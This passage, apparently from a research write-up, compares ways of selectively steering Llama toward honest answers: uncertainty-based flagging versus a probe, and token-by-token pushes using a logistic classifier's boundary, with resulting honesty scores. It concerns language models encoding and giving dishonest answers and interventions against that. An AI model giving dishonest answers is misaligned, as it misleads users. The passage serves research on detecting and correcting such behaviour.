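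The decision rule can use the model's uncertainty instead of the encoding. In Llama, flagging questions where the model was uncertain about the first token of its answer kept 90 per cent of the original gain, compared with 65 per cent for the probe, but it also lost more correct answers. Herbster and colleagues decide token by token, using the boundary of their logistic classifier. Their selective methods preserved general abilities better than pushing every token equally. One of them reflects an encoding across the boundary, so encodings further on the wrong side get a larger push, but it raised Llama's honesty score less, to 62 compared with 75 for the uniform push.
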